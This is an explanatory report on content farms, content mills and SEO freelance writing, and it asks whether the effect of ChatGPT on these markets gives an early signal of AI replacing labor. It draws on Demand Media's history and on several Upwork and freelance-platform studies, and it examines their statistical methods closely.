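# Content farms, affiliate sites and SEO writing as an early sign of generative AI replacing labor

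## How low-value content markets work and why they might show AI's effects first

Low-value content markets supply text that buyers want in bulk and at low cost, usually to draw visitors from search engines. Someone searches Google for "how to hang a door" and lands on a short article that a freelancer wrote for a few dollars, and an advertiser pays to appear beside it. These markets grew up in the 2000s. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could make a roughly similar article in seconds with generative AI, software that composes text or images on request. Cheap web text was among the first goods that AI could make well enough to sell, so some economists look to this market for early signs of how AI will affect other work.

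### Who pays whom

A content farm is a website or network that publishes large amounts of cheap text to earn advertising money from search or social traffic. Advertisers pay the farm, often through a network such as Google's AdSense, and the farm pays the writers. An affiliate site earns a commission from retailers when readers follow its links and buy, and its typical article is a product review or a "best of" list. A content mill sells bulk articles to clients instead of publishing them itself, and pays freelancers by the word to write them. All these businesses want search engine optimization (SEO) writing, which is text whose main purpose is to rank high in search results.

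Content farms buy text and content mills sell it, although people often use the two terms as synonyms. Cheaper text lowers a farm's costs, but a mill can lose clients once they are able to generate articles themselves.

In *Content Mills Don't Work*, Kayla Schilthuis-Ihrig describes how content mills operate, based on her experience writing for one. Writers join and wait for assignments, or bid for them on an internal job board. A client orders blog posts, product listings or landing pages, sometimes hundreds at once. A writer takes an order on a short deadline, the client may ask for revisions, and the writer gets paid once the client accepts the text. Her last assignment was a set of listings for car parts, though she did not own a car. The only SEO guidance she received was to use a keyword five times per article.

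Before ChatGPT, rates for this work ranged from under one cent to about seven cents a word. Textbroker, a content mill founded in 2005, grades its writers by stars. Its price page *Find The Right Copywriter For Your Web Project!*, from 2020 or later, lists 1.5, 2.0, 2.7 and 7.2 cents a word for four levels of quality, plus 40 cents per order. A text at the lowest level "could contain spelling, grammatical and punctuation mistakes". Writers earned 0.7, 1.0, 1.4 and 5.0 cents a word, according to the money-saving site Frugal for Less. A writer's blog post, *Textbroker's Star Rating System* (2016), gives the same figures for the three lower levels. If the client and writer rates applied at the same time, Textbroker kept about half of what clients paid at the three lower levels and three tenths at the top. At those rates, a 500-word article from a three-star writer cost the client $10 plus the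 order fee and earned the writer $5.

WriterAccess, a competing mill, paid somewhat more. It charges clients 2 to 10 cents a word in its basic marketplace, according to its *Content pricing*, and tells writers they keep 70 percent, or 1.4 to 7 cents. Freelance journalism paid far better. Columbia Journalism Review put the typical rate at about 20 cents a word, based on fees reported by writers.

Per-word rates don't show how fast people write, so hourly earnings are a useful check. In April 2021, the advice site Make Living Writing surveyed 712 full-time freelance writers in the United States (*Writers on Textbroker, Upwork Earning Signficantly Less*). Among those who found clients through mills or gig platforms, 57 percent averaged about $20 an hour or less, compared with 34 percent of the others. The survey also found that 23 percent earned $20 or less for a post of 500 to 750 words, or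 at most 4 cents a word. It recruited partly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for low-paid piecework, so the earnings figures are rough, but the gap between the two groups is probably real.

### When an article is worth publishing

The owner of a content farm faces the same decision for every possible article, and one rule covers it:

publish if expected visits × revenue per visit > cost of the article

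At 2 cents a word, a 500-word article costs $10. If the page earns $5 per thousand visits, each visit brings in half a cent, so the article needs 2,000 visits to pay for itself. An AI-written article that costs 5 cents needs only 10 visits.

An affiliate site follows the same rule, but its revenue comes from sales commissions. Suppose one reader in ten follows a link, one in twenty of those buys, and the retailer pays $4 per sale. Revenue per visit is then 0.10 × 0.05 × $4, or 2 cents, and the $10 article breaks even at 500 visits. These numbers are illustrative, but higher revenue per visit explains why affiliate sites could often afford better-paid writers than pages that earned money only from advertising.

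The rule also shows why cheap text does more than replace writers. Most topics attract few searches. At $10 an article nobody covers a question that only 300 people will ever look up; at 5 cents it is worth covering. A fall in cost therefore raises the number of articles while it changes who writes them, and the total amount of paid human writing can go either way. A simple identity keeps these effects apart:

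human writing work = number of articles × share written by people × hours per article

A hypothetical site owner has 5,100 possible topics. Of these, 100 would draw more than 2,000 visits each, 500 would draw between 400 and 2,000, and 4,500 would draw between 10 and 400. Revenue stays at half a cent per visit.

| How the owner gets articles | Articles | Share written by people | Hours per article | Hours of human writing |
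|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers write them, $10 each | 100 | 100% | 1 | 100 |
| Freelancers rework AI drafts, $2 each | 600 | 100% | 0.2 | 120 |
| AI writes nearly all, 5 cents each; freelancers keep the 50 best topics | 5,100 | about 1% | 1 | 50 |

When freelancers rework AI drafts, each article takes a fifth of the time, but the owner orders six times as many, so human work rises. When AI writes nearly everything, output grows fifty-fold and human work halves. The first outcome is well known in economics. Lower prices can raise employment if buyers respond by buying much more, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note in *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence. Here, human work rises only if the number of articles people work on grows by a larger factor than the hours per article shrink.

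The identity also helps in interpreting evidence. A web crawl can estimate how many articles exist and what share people wrote, but not the hours spent writing them. Counts of freelance job postings roughly track the articles for which clients still want a human writer, but they don't measure hours either.

The example makes cheap text look more profitable than it is because it holds the visits to each topic fixed. In practice, publishers compete for the same searches. If ten sites cover a question that one site used to cover, the expected visits to each article fall, and some articles that looked profitable at 5 cents are not. The search engine can also change the visits to a whole site at once, as happened to the largest of the content farms long before ChatGPT.

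### Demand Media and the Panda update

Demand Media, a California company founded in 2006 that owned the how-to site eHow, applied the publishing rule systematically. Its software matched popular search terms with keywords advertisers were paying for, as the WNYC Studios radio segment *News Ex Machina* explained. It then estimated what each article would earn before anyone wrote it, Poynter (2009) reported. Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) summed up the strategy as cutting the cost of content below what advertisers would pay, then enormously increasing the volume.

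In the second quarter of 2010, more than 10,000 freelancers produced over 5,700 articles and videos a day for Demand Media, according to the company's stock-market filing, quoted in TheDomains' *Demand Media Files for Its IPO Today* (2010). Writers got around $15 for a few hundred words, according to RealClearMarkets' *Demand Media's Planet of the Algorithms* (2011). That is 3 to 5 cents a word for an article of 300 to 500 words, more than most of Textbroker's writers received. Yahoo and AOL were building versions of the same model. According to MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010), these companies all assumed that online content pays only at massive scale.

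Demand Media (2012) reported that its own websites earned $13.45 per thousand page views in 2010. At that rate, an article needed about 1,100 views to cover a $15 writer's fee. The actual break-even point was higher because the company also paid for copy editing, fact checking and hosting.

Demand Media's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2011 that it filed with US regulators, describes how the company aimed for content with a predicted return above a minimum threshold. Because visits arrive over years, the company measured the return on each quarter's articles as an annual discount rate, the rate at which the present value of later advertising revenue, less some direct costs, equals what the articles cost to make. A $15 article that earns $10 after one year and another $10 after two returns about 21.5 percent a year. The company calculated 58 percent for the articles of the third quarter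 of 2008. Managing Greatness' *Demand Media* (2010), a blog post by an employee of the competing site Answers.com, pointed out that the company might have picked its best quarter to show investors, and the company itself warned them not to generalize from it.

The rule's weak point was its first term, expected visits. In 2011 about 54 percent of eHow's page views came from Google searches. On February 24 of that year, Google announced a ranking change, later known as Panda, in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). The change targeted pages that copied others or added little of use, and it noticeably affected 11.8 percent of queries in the United States. Within days, Weintraub's *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?* (2011) reported that rivals such as Mahalo had fallen while eHow had escaped. In April Google (2011) extended the change to all English-language users and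 applied it to more low-quality sites. Demand Media dated the decline in eHow's traffic to that quarter.

Writers felt the effect in the autumn. Freelancers told Mangalindan (2011), in *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?*, that they used to choose from tens of thousands of assignments a day and now saw 500, sometimes 150. This probably overstates the drop. Demand Media had been producing fewer than 6,000 items a day, so the earlier figure must have included a large backlog of unclaimed titles. The company's accounts are firmer evidence. Its investment in intangible assets fell by 59 percent in the last quarter of 2011 from a year earlier, because it was spending less on content for eHow.

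Over the same year Demand Media's revenue rose 28 percent to a record $324.9 million. Both could happen because articles earn money for years, so a publisher that expects fewer visits can stop buying new ones while the old ones still bring in revenue. Work for writers therefore fell before the company's business declined. eHow's visitors from the United States fell from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to Benton's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. Demand Media's *Form 10-K* for 2013 reports that its combined losses of Google traffic that year were larger than in any earlier year.

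Economists call this derived demand. Demand Media bought articles about hanging doors for the traffic they brought, and it needed writers only as long as that traffic was worth more than the articles cost. In 2011 thousands of freelancers lost most of one source of income, even though no machine could do their work.

### The case for an early indicator, and four tests of it

In *AI's first substitution*, Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-spending company Ramp, argues for watching freelancers because AI is likely to affect them first. He expects that figures for the whole workforce will not show AI's effect for years, because they include nurses, chefs and construction workers, whose jobs it affects less. Companies can let freelancers' contracts expire or stop posting new ones without paying severance or going through a personnel process. Freelancers also do well-defined tasks,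 such as writing a blog post or designing a logo, which require little knowledge of the client's organization and which language models handle well. Ramp's data show companies moving money from freelance marketplaces to AI providers. Kharazian cautions that substitution inside firms does not imply job losses across the economy.

Cheap web text fits the argument better than most freelance work. Demand Media had no written agreement with the vast majority of its freelancers beyond the single article each chose to write. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues rate tasks by the knowledge they require, the clarity of the goal, their dependence on other tasks and the context they need. A 500-word article on a given keyword is simple by all four measures. Buyers also tolerated errors. Textbroker paid writers 0.7 cents a word for text it sold with a warning about spelling mistakes, and a model only had to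 match that quality to compete.

The same features also give reason to doubt that the content market can predict anything about other jobs, since most jobs lack them. An employee usually does many connected tasks, knows things about the firm that no brief contains, and costs money to dismiss. Whether the market is still a useful guide to such jobs depends on four tests, which concern the timing, cause and direction of its changes and the ways in which it is unusual.

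To serve as an early sign, the market for low-value content has to show AI's effects before other markets do. If freelance writing and customer support shrink in the same quarter, the decline in writing is no advance warning. A very long lead is also a problem, because after years of waiting, forecasters can't easily tell whether other occupations will follow later or not at all.

The cause must also be the same. Here that cause is labor substitution, in which a buyer gets from AI the work it would otherwise have paid a person to do. Interest rates, the end of the pandemic boom in online work, or an oversupply of freelancers could each cut writers' earnings without AI. Demand Media fails this test because automation did not cause the 2011 collapse in its assignments.

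The direction of the effect also has to carry over from writing to other work. AI might reduce human writing because buyers already have all the articles they can use, while in software or law the lower price creates so much new demand that hours rise. A prediction based on writing would then be wrong about the direction, even though both markets were responding to the same technology. The identity above applies to any trade that sells countable output, but its terms may not move in other trades as they do in writing.

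Finally, the market must not be changing for reasons specific to it. This differs from the test of cause, because AI can cause the change through a channel that other occupations don't have. If a search engine uses AI to answer a question on its own results page, the reader never visits the article and the publisher stops commissioning more like it. The writer has lost work to AI, but no buyer has replaced the writer with a model. Few other workers depend on traffic that one company can redirect, and Google's rules for low-quality pages changed again in the years after ChatGPT. Cheap web text seems most likely to fail this test, and the comparison with Panda is most useful here.

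### Separating AI from everything else

To test for cause, researchers need an estimate of what would have happened without AI. The commonest tool in this literature is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose a freelance marketplace has these monthly counts of job postings:

| Type of job | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
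|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Work that AI cannot do | 100 | 90 | −10 |

The estimated effect of AI is −30 − (−10) = −20 postings. The method treats the comparison group's loss of 10 postings as the marketplace-wide decline, so it attributes only 20 of the 30 lost postings to AI.

That subtraction is valid only if the two kinds of job would have followed parallel paths without ChatGPT. Researchers usually check that the paths were parallel beforehand, which helps but doesn't prove they would have stayed parallel. Any other shock that hits only writing gets counted as part of ChatGPT's effect. For example, a difference-in-differences comparison of how-to articles with logo design through 2011 would have shown a large negative effect caused by Google. AI can also change the comparison group. If clients spend what they save on articles on more video editing, postings for video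 editors rise, and the estimate overstates the loss in writing.

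## Writers' earnings on Upwork after ChatGPT

Upwork is one of the largest online marketplaces for freelance work. Clients post short jobs, from data entry to software development, and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Each freelancer's public profile lists past contracts and reviews. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses these profiles to compare writers with freelancers in other trades before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, with a difference-in-differences design.

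In April 2023, researchers downloaded every profile visible in Upwork's search, nearly 570,000 across 215 occupations. They kept people who worked in a single field and dropped those whose first job paid a suspiciously low or high amount, since some freelancers fake early contracts to build a record. For the remaining 79,322, they reconstructed the jobs started and money earned each month from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared freelancers who offered writing, proofreading and copyediting with those in less affected occupations. They excluded designers and illustrators from this comparison because image generators had already reached their field.

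Relative to the comparison group, writers started 2 percent fewer jobs a month after ChatGPT and earned 5.2 percent less. The two groups had moved in parallel before the release, and the gap grew over the following months. The authors ran the same test on design and art freelancers, using the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 (April 2022) and Midjourney (July 2022):

| Monthly outcome per freelancer | Writers, after ChatGPT | Designers and artists, after the image generators |
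|---|---|---|
| Jobs started | −2.0% | −2.1% |
| Earnings | −5.2% | −5.2% |
| Chance of starting any job | −1.2 points | −1.4 points |
| Jobs, in months with work | −4.7% | −1.8% |
| Earnings, in months with work | −5.1% (could be chance) | −2.8% (could be chance) |

The image result helps test the cause, because something else that hit writers in December 2022 could not explain losses among illustrators that began the previous spring. But the result is fragile. In a Poisson model, a standard method for counts such as jobs per month, the standard error was six times the estimated effect of image generators on jobs. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found no significant change in image-related work on a leading freelance platform.

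The evidence that writers' earnings fell is stronger than the evidence for how much they fell. Matching writers with similar freelancers in other trades gives a fall of 7.4 percent, and comparing writers with their own results a year earlier gives 9.5 percent. Without the control variables for past work and ratings, the estimated fall is 3.5 percent and could be due to chance.

### What the loss came to in dollars

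The average freelancer in the text sample earned $181 a month on Upwork. A loss of 5.2 percent is about $9, which a three-star Textbroker writer would have earned from two 500-word articles. Earnings were very uneven. Freelancers started a job in only 18 percent of months, so they averaged about $1,000 in a month with work, and they earned more than $570 in only one month in twenty. A 5 percent loss in a month with work is about $50.

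The 2 percent fall in jobs is probably an underestimate, because both of its components fell by more. The chance of getting any work fell by 1.2 percentage points, which Hui and colleagues put at about a tenth of its earlier level, although their introduction gives the fall as 1.2 percent. Writers who still found work started 4.7 percent fewer jobs.

The discrepancy comes from how the authors handled months without work. They converted each count y with the inverse hyperbolic sine:

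ln(y + √(y² + 1))

For large numbers, this conversion behaves like a logarithm, so a fall of 0.02 in the converted value means a fall of about 2 percent in the original number. Unlike a logarithm, it accepts zero. It converts one job to 0.88 and no jobs to 0. If a writer starts one job in each of 18 months out of 100 and none in the others, the average converted value is 0.18 × 0.88, or 0.158. Losing a tenth of those jobs lowers the average by 0.016, which looks like a 1.6 percent loss although the true loss is 10 percent.

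The Poisson model in the paper's appendix doesn't require this conversion, and it estimates that writers started about 14 percent fewer jobs. For earnings, the conversion makes the result depend on the unit, so the 5.2 percent figure would be different if earnings were counted in cents instead of dollars. If earnings fell in proportion to jobs, the average loss was nearer $25 a month than $9. Both amounts are small, mainly because most people in the sample earned little on Upwork to begin with.

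### Why a strong record gave no protection

Hui and colleagues found that writers with higher standing on Upwork did not lose less, even though clients have more reason to keep them. This held for all six measures of standing they tested: number of past jobs, past earnings, the skill level that past clients had asked for, Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, hourly rate, and success rate. Writers with the badge lost about 14 percent of their earnings, compared with 5.4 percent for those without it. Writers with higher past earnings also tended to lose more, though this pattern was weaker. The number of past jobs made no clear difference.

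*Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), the INFORMS press release for the paper, overstates the result for past earnings. The paper converts past earnings to the same log-like scale, so a freelancer who had earned about 2.7 times as much as another lost a further 1.7 percent of monthly income. The press release quotes Hui as saying that every extra 1 percent of past earnings cost a freelancer that further 1.7 percent, and the paper words it similarly. That would mean someone who had earned 60 percent more than a colleague lost everything.

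Even the correct figures don't prove that top writers lost a larger share of their work. If one writer starts a job in 40 percent of months and another in 5 percent, and each loses a tenth of those jobs, the first writer's chance of starting a job falls by 4 percentage points and the second's by half a point. On the converted scale, the first writer's loss looks eight times as large, although both lost the same share. Hui and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with the Poisson model, and they describe the evidence on top freelancers as suggestive. They can still say that a good record did not keep writers from losing work.

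Hui and his co-authors cannot choose among several explanations, because they see neither job postings nor who uses AI. Top freelancers may take on different kinds of jobs, which AI does well. They also charge more and did not cut their prices much after the release, so a cheap substitute would hurt them most. In a later summary, Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui and his co-authors favor the explanation that AI narrows differences in quality. Experiments on writing and customer support found that AI tools help weaker workers more than strong ones. If an average writer with ChatGPT produces nearly what a top writer does, clients have less reason to pay for the top writer.

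Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tested that idea on Upwork with a longer record: 49,610 freelancers in all fields and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They split freelancers by the strength of their profiles, measured by how much their self-description, credentials and reviews had raised their predicted number of contracts before ChatGPT. In the fields most exposed to AI, the lead of strong profiles over weak ones shrank by about 6 percent more than in unexposed fields, and by 10 percent more in the last four quarters. Work also moved toward cheaper freelancers, by about 8 percent in those quarters, though over the whole period this shift was too small to rule out chance. Both changes would be expected if clients came to treat freelancers as interchangeable and chose on price. However, this study also uses a log-like transformation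 of contract counts, many of which are zero, so part of the narrowing could again arise because freelancers with more contracts can lose more of them.

A rival explanation is that written proposals stopped working as a signal of a freelancer's ability. A tailored proposal used to take time, and able freelancers found it easier to write one, so clients could treat a good proposal as evidence of a good worker. Economists call this costly signaling. ChatGPT lets anyone produce such a proposal in seconds. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the effect on Freelancer.com, a competing marketplace, using 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score a large share of the proposals on nine points, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job post, and gave no credit for tailoring to text pasted from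 the freelancer's other applications.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $150. By the spring of 2024, the same difference was worth about $15, and applications per job had risen from 29 to 63. Among proposals written with Upwork's own AI tool, those that freelancers spent more time on scored lower.

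Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market and removed the proposals from it. In this simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often, and average pay fell 5 percent. Able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they lost work once clients could compare only prices and public records.

This mechanism is real, but it doesn't explain the losses of Top Rated writers well. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the record clients can see, including reviews and past jobs, explains only about 3 percent of the differences in ability that proposals revealed. The able freelancers who lose in their simulation are therefore mostly not the ones with badges. Clients on Freelancer.com also gave reputation more weight once ChatGPT had made letters easy to write. They valued a one-standard-deviation better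 reputation score as much as a bid about $28 lower before ChatGPT, and $46 lower after. That should have helped freelancers with good records. On Upwork, however, Siddiq and Zhang found that reviews and badges lost weight along with everything else on the profile.

The two results come from different platforms, and one covers only coding jobs under $250. For writers, the narrower gap in quality seems the better of the two explanations, because ChatGPT produces text. Easily written proposals may still have made matters worse for them, because a client hiring a writer could also read the cover letter as a sample of the work. Experience is not a disadvantage everywhere, since in US payroll data the youngest employees in exposed occupations are the ones who have lost ground.

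### Moving to other work

*Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (2024), by Yiu, Seamans, Raj and Liu, examines how Upwork freelancers changed the jobs they applied for. It finds that freelancers applied in a narrower range of specialties and moved away from both their own past pattern and their peers'. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes a version of the study that covers 312,143 freelancers. Those already active before ChatGPT sent between 51 and 62 percent fewer applications afterwards. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, because some freelancers in any fixed group leave the platform over time.

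Freelancers' responses depended on whether demand or supply had changed. In copywriting and translation, where demand fell, freelancers were more likely to move into entirely new kinds of work. In software and data analysis, demand held up better, but many more people applied for jobs, often from abroad. Established freelancers in those fields stayed in them and bid on fewer jobs worth over $1,000 and more lower-paying ones. Total earnings and contracts on the platform stayed steady, so the writers' losses were either too small to noticeably affect the totals or offset elsewhere.

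*Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, the version later published in the journal Organization Science, also found that freelancers more exposed to AI left their old fields. But it found that they bid on higher-value contracts. Both this and the earlier finding about cheaper jobs can be true, since the earlier one concerned fields crowded by newcomers and the later one compares freelancers by exposure. It isn't settled whether displaced writers moved to higher-priced or lower-priced work. Highly skilled freelancers were less likely to reduce their activity or change fields, perhaps because they had more invested in their old ones.

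Liu and colleagues also studied income, using data from September 2021 to August 2023 on 132,260 freelancers who bid both before and after the release. An early version of the paper reported that many people who had done text jobs were now bidding on programming, which ChatGPT had made easier for beginners. Programming jobs on the platform paid about 44 percent more than others. A revised version compares freelancers by the share of their earlier bids that were in submarkets where the work is close to what language models do. Among people who had earned money before the release, those who had bid only in such submarkets lost 11.6 percent of their monthly income relative to freelancers who had bid only elsewhere. The loss was 20.8 percent for those who kept depending on the same work without moving into programming, while those who moved had no significant loss.

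These losses are large for people who depend on the platform. Active earners made $493 a month on average, so a loss of 20.8 percent comes to about $1,230 a year. About 92 percent of the freelancers live in developing economies, where average output per person is about $6,800 a year. The figure is far above Hui and colleagues' $9 a month partly because it excludes the many registered freelancers who earn nothing.

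Freelancers chose whether to switch to programming, and those who did were mostly already doing well. They might have kept their income anyway, so their experience does not show that a writer could avoid the loss by learning to code. Freelancers with a perfect five-star rating raised the programming share of their bids by 7 percentage points, against 1.4 points for everyone else. Those who had earned money before ChatGPT's release raised it by almost 11 points, while those who had earned nothing cut it slightly. Programming postings fell about as much as those in the other exposed fields, and competition for each programming job rose by more.

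Liu and colleagues disagree with *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change* about who moved. *Worker Repositioning* found that skilled freelancers moved less, but the two studies define skill differently. Liu and colleagues use ratings and earnings, which mainly separate active freelancers from people who rarely win a job. *Worker Repositioning* uses the skill level required by past jobs, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A specialist editor with demanding clients and a busy writer of product descriptions could both count as skilled, but the editor has more to lose by starting again.

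### Who and what the Upwork data miss

Hui and colleagues saw each profile once, in April 2023. Writers who had closed their accounts or hidden their profiles by then are missing from the data. Those who gave up were probably among those who lost most, so the estimated loss is probably too small. Changes of field also bias the estimate, but in a less predictable direction. A former writer whose profile said "web developer" in April 2023 counts as a developer in every earlier month too, and anyone who listed two fields is excluded. If those who switched also did better, as Liu and colleagues found, leaving them out makes the remaining writers look worse off than all the people who were writers in 2022. Departures seem likely to matter more than changes of field, but the data cannot confirm this.

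The data also leave out work done elsewhere, so a writer who lost a client on Upwork and gained one by email appears only to have lost work. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research which found that few freelancers use several platforms at once and that online and offline hiring rarely replace each other, but that research predates ChatGPT.

The comparison group is also a problem because ChatGPT could help with programming, customer service and office tasks. If freelancers in those fields lost some work to it, comparing writers with them understates the writers' total loss, so the authors call their estimate a lower bound. Displaced writers who crowd into the comparison occupations have a similar effect.

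Lower income per writer also doesn't establish that AI replaced writers' labor, because an oversupply of freelancers would lower it too, and Hui and colleagues state that they cannot tell the two causes apart. Liu and colleagues could distinguish them because they had data on job postings. They found that jobs in exposed submarkets fell by about 22 percent and bids by about 17 percent. Bids per job therefore rose because there were fewer jobs, not because there were more applicants. Counts of postings like this one show larger declines than Hui and colleagues' 2 percent because they measure what clients order, not what the remaining freelancers earn.

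Hui and colleagues had only five months of data after the launch, and for most of that time the public had the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Siddiq and Zhang's longer record shows that the decline continued. Contracts in translation, the most exposed field, fell by 7 percent relative to unexposed fields over the whole period after ChatGPT, and by 9.6 percent in the four quarters to March 2026. Their data come from a single snapshot taken more than three years after the release, so they miss everyone who left in between. They also exclude newcomers, because they cover only people who had at least one contract in 2022. Among the freelancers covered, the loss grew after the first months, when clients might have been merely trying out a new tool.

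Upwork's writing category combines search-optimized blog posts with proofreading, technical editing and other work that clients buy for reasons unrelated to search traffic, so these results don't isolate the effect on cheap web text. If writers of the simplest articles lost the most, as seems likely since the quality bar for those articles is low, the average for all writers understates their losses.

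## The freelance jobs clients stopped posting

Job postings record what clients order, so they measure labor substitution more directly than freelancers' profiles do. Two studies counted millions of postings from around the release of ChatGPT. Both found that clients cut back on writing jobs, but the rest of the market was growing in one study and shrinking in the other, which changes how large the effect looks.

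### Writing, coding and images

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, analyzed 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023 on an unnamed leading global freelance platform. Clients tag each posting with the skills it needs. An algorithm grouped tags that tended to appear together, and the authors sorted these clusters by how exposed they were to AI. They classed writing, engineering, and software, app and web development as automation-prone. They compared these with data entry, audio services and video services, which they call manual-intensive, although little of that work is manual in the ordinary sense.

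Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for automation-prone jobs fell 21 percent relative to the comparison group. Postings for writing jobs fell 30 percent, those for software, app and web development fell 21 percent, and those for engineering fell 10 percent, though the engineering drop could be due to chance. Postings for image work fell 17 percent in the year after the first public image generators arrived in July 2022, with graphic design down 18 percent and 3D modeling down 16 percent.

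Demirci and colleagues repeated the estimates with three other statistical methods. Postings for writing jobs fell the most under all four, by 21 to 32 percent depending on the method. For 3D modeling, one method showed almost no effect.

Writing postings on this platform did not fall first, which counts against the idea that cheap text gives an early warning of AI replacing labor. Postings for image work had already fallen about 13 percent before ChatGPT came out, and programming postings fell during the same eight months as writing postings, though by less.

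To test whether ChatGPT caused the decline, the researchers measured how often people searched Google for phrases such as "ChatGPT writing" or "ChatGPT data entry". Postings fell about 8 percent for each standard deviation of extra search interest in a cluster. This is consistent with ChatGPT replacing freelancers, but there are so few clusters that it adds little to the ranking above. The researchers also dropped the platform's search engine optimization cluster because its postings had not moved in parallel with the others before ChatGPT. The results therefore include SEO articles only where clients tagged them as writing, a cluster that also covers proofreading, ghostwriting and editing.

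### Sorting jobs by what a language model can do

A single writing cluster can't show which kinds of text clients stopped ordering. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than 3 million postings from another unnamed platform much more finely:

1. They took only the skill tags of each posting and turned them into a phrase, such as "Expert in ghostwriting, writing, ebook, creative writing, english".
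2. A language model converted each phrase into a list of 384 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings got similar numbers. This kept "news writing style" and "news writing" together when the platform renamed the tag.
3. Software compressed the lists and grouped postings that lay close together, with at least 1,000 postings in a group. This produced 286 clusters.
4. Two of the authors labeled the clusters by hand according to what a language model could do, and settled on 55 labels they felt sure of. They wrote instructions for OpenAI's model GPT-4o to do the same labeling, refined them until the model matched 93 percent of those 55, and had it label all 286.
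5. They reviewed the model's labels, overruled it where they disagreed, and merged small or unstable clusters until 116 remained.

In 2024, the authors gave each cluster one of three labels, considering only what models could do in November 2022. Twelve clusters are substitutable, meaning a client without expertise could get similar quality from a language model alone. Another 59 are complementary, because the work still needs an expert but a model cuts the expert's time by at least half. The other 45 are unaffected, because a model saves less time than that, and they serve as the comparison group. When the authors assigned the labels, they already knew from earlier studies that writing jobs had shrunk, which may have swayed some borderline labels.

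After ChatGPT's release, postings in the substitutable clusters fell by 24 percent relative to the unaffected ones (25 percent in the paper's introduction). Allowing for the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 37 percent. It was concentrated in jobs that clients expected to last up to three weeks, which made up about half of substitutable postings and fell by 25 percent. Postings for longer jobs fell by 6 to 13 percent, which could be chance.

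Individual clusters varied far more:

| Type of job | Change relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| "About Us" pages | −59% |
| Real-estate copy | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% |
| Blog writing | −20% |
| AI-powered chatbots | +179% |

Postings for fiction, editing and explainer-video scripts showed no clear fall. Teutloff and colleagues warn that some clusters were already following different trends before ChatGPT, and advise trusting only the largest rises and falls.

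Jobs writing "About Us" pages had one of the two largest falls. A change in search traffic can't explain this, because these pages describe a company to people who have already found its website. Clients probably stopped ordering them because a business owner knows the facts and can have ChatGPT write them up in a minute. Jobs writing blog posts, which clients often buy for search traffic, fell by much less.

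Demand for freelance work that complements AI held up overall, but postings seeking novices in those fields fell by about 15 percent. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that companies gave AI tools to their own inexperienced staff and hired fewer inexperienced freelancers.

### A fall of 24 percent or 11 percent

Postings in the unaffected clusters grew by 17 percent after ChatGPT's release, so a substitutable job could fall well behind them without falling much in number. Suppose each group starts with 100 postings a week. The unaffected group rises to 117. Substitutable work ends up 24 percent below the level it would have reached by keeping pace:

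117 × 0.76 ≈ 89

Other jobs grew by 17 percent, and clients posted 24 percent fewer substitutable jobs than if those had grown at the same rate. That is about 11 percent fewer than before. Teutloff and colleagues put the absolute fall at 7 percent because they subtract 17 from 24, a shortcut that is accurate only for small changes. At that growth rate, an absolute fall of 7 percent would be a relative fall of about 21 percent, not 24.

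On Demirci and colleagues' platform the comparison group shrank, so the same arithmetic works in the other direction:

| Type of job | Change in the comparison group | Change relative to it | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutable work (Teutloff and colleagues) | +17% | −24% | −11% |
| Writing (Demirci and colleagues) | −12% | −30% | −39% |
| Software, app and web development (Demirci and colleagues) | −12% | −21% | −30% |

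The actual changes in the last two rows are calculated from the averages Demirci and colleagues publish for each cluster. All these figures are rough, because both studies average logarithms of the counts. They give a small cluster as much weight as a large one, and Demirci and colleagues also give a small country as much weight as the United States.

Postings for blog writing fell 20 percent relative to a comparison group, but that group grew by 17 percent, so clients posted only about 6 percent fewer blog jobs than before. Postings for "About Us" pages fell by about half, both relative to the comparison group and in absolute number.

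### Whether AI moved the comparison group

These estimates are too large if AI itself made the comparison group grow. Substitutable work lost 24 percent because of AI if AI caused none of that group's 17 percent growth, but only 11 percent, its actual decline, if AI caused all of it.

New jobs building AI systems could have added postings to the comparison group, but there is little sign of that. Teutloff and colleagues put chatbots and machine learning in the complementary group, so their growth does not affect the comparison. Demirci and colleagues found only 903 postings that asked for ChatGPT skills, 88 percent of them in automation-prone work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025) found that 1.7 percent of Freelancer.com postings between ChatGPT's release and April 2024 involved generative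 AI.

The indirect route, in which clients spend on video what they save on articles, is harder to rule out. Shibu's *AI Is Impacting Jobs. Here Are the Gigs Affected the Most* cites a count by the labor-market site Bloomberry, which found that video-editing posts on Upwork rose 39 percent between November 2022 and February 2024. But demand for video could have grown for many other reasons, and neither posting study tracks how individual clients used their savings.

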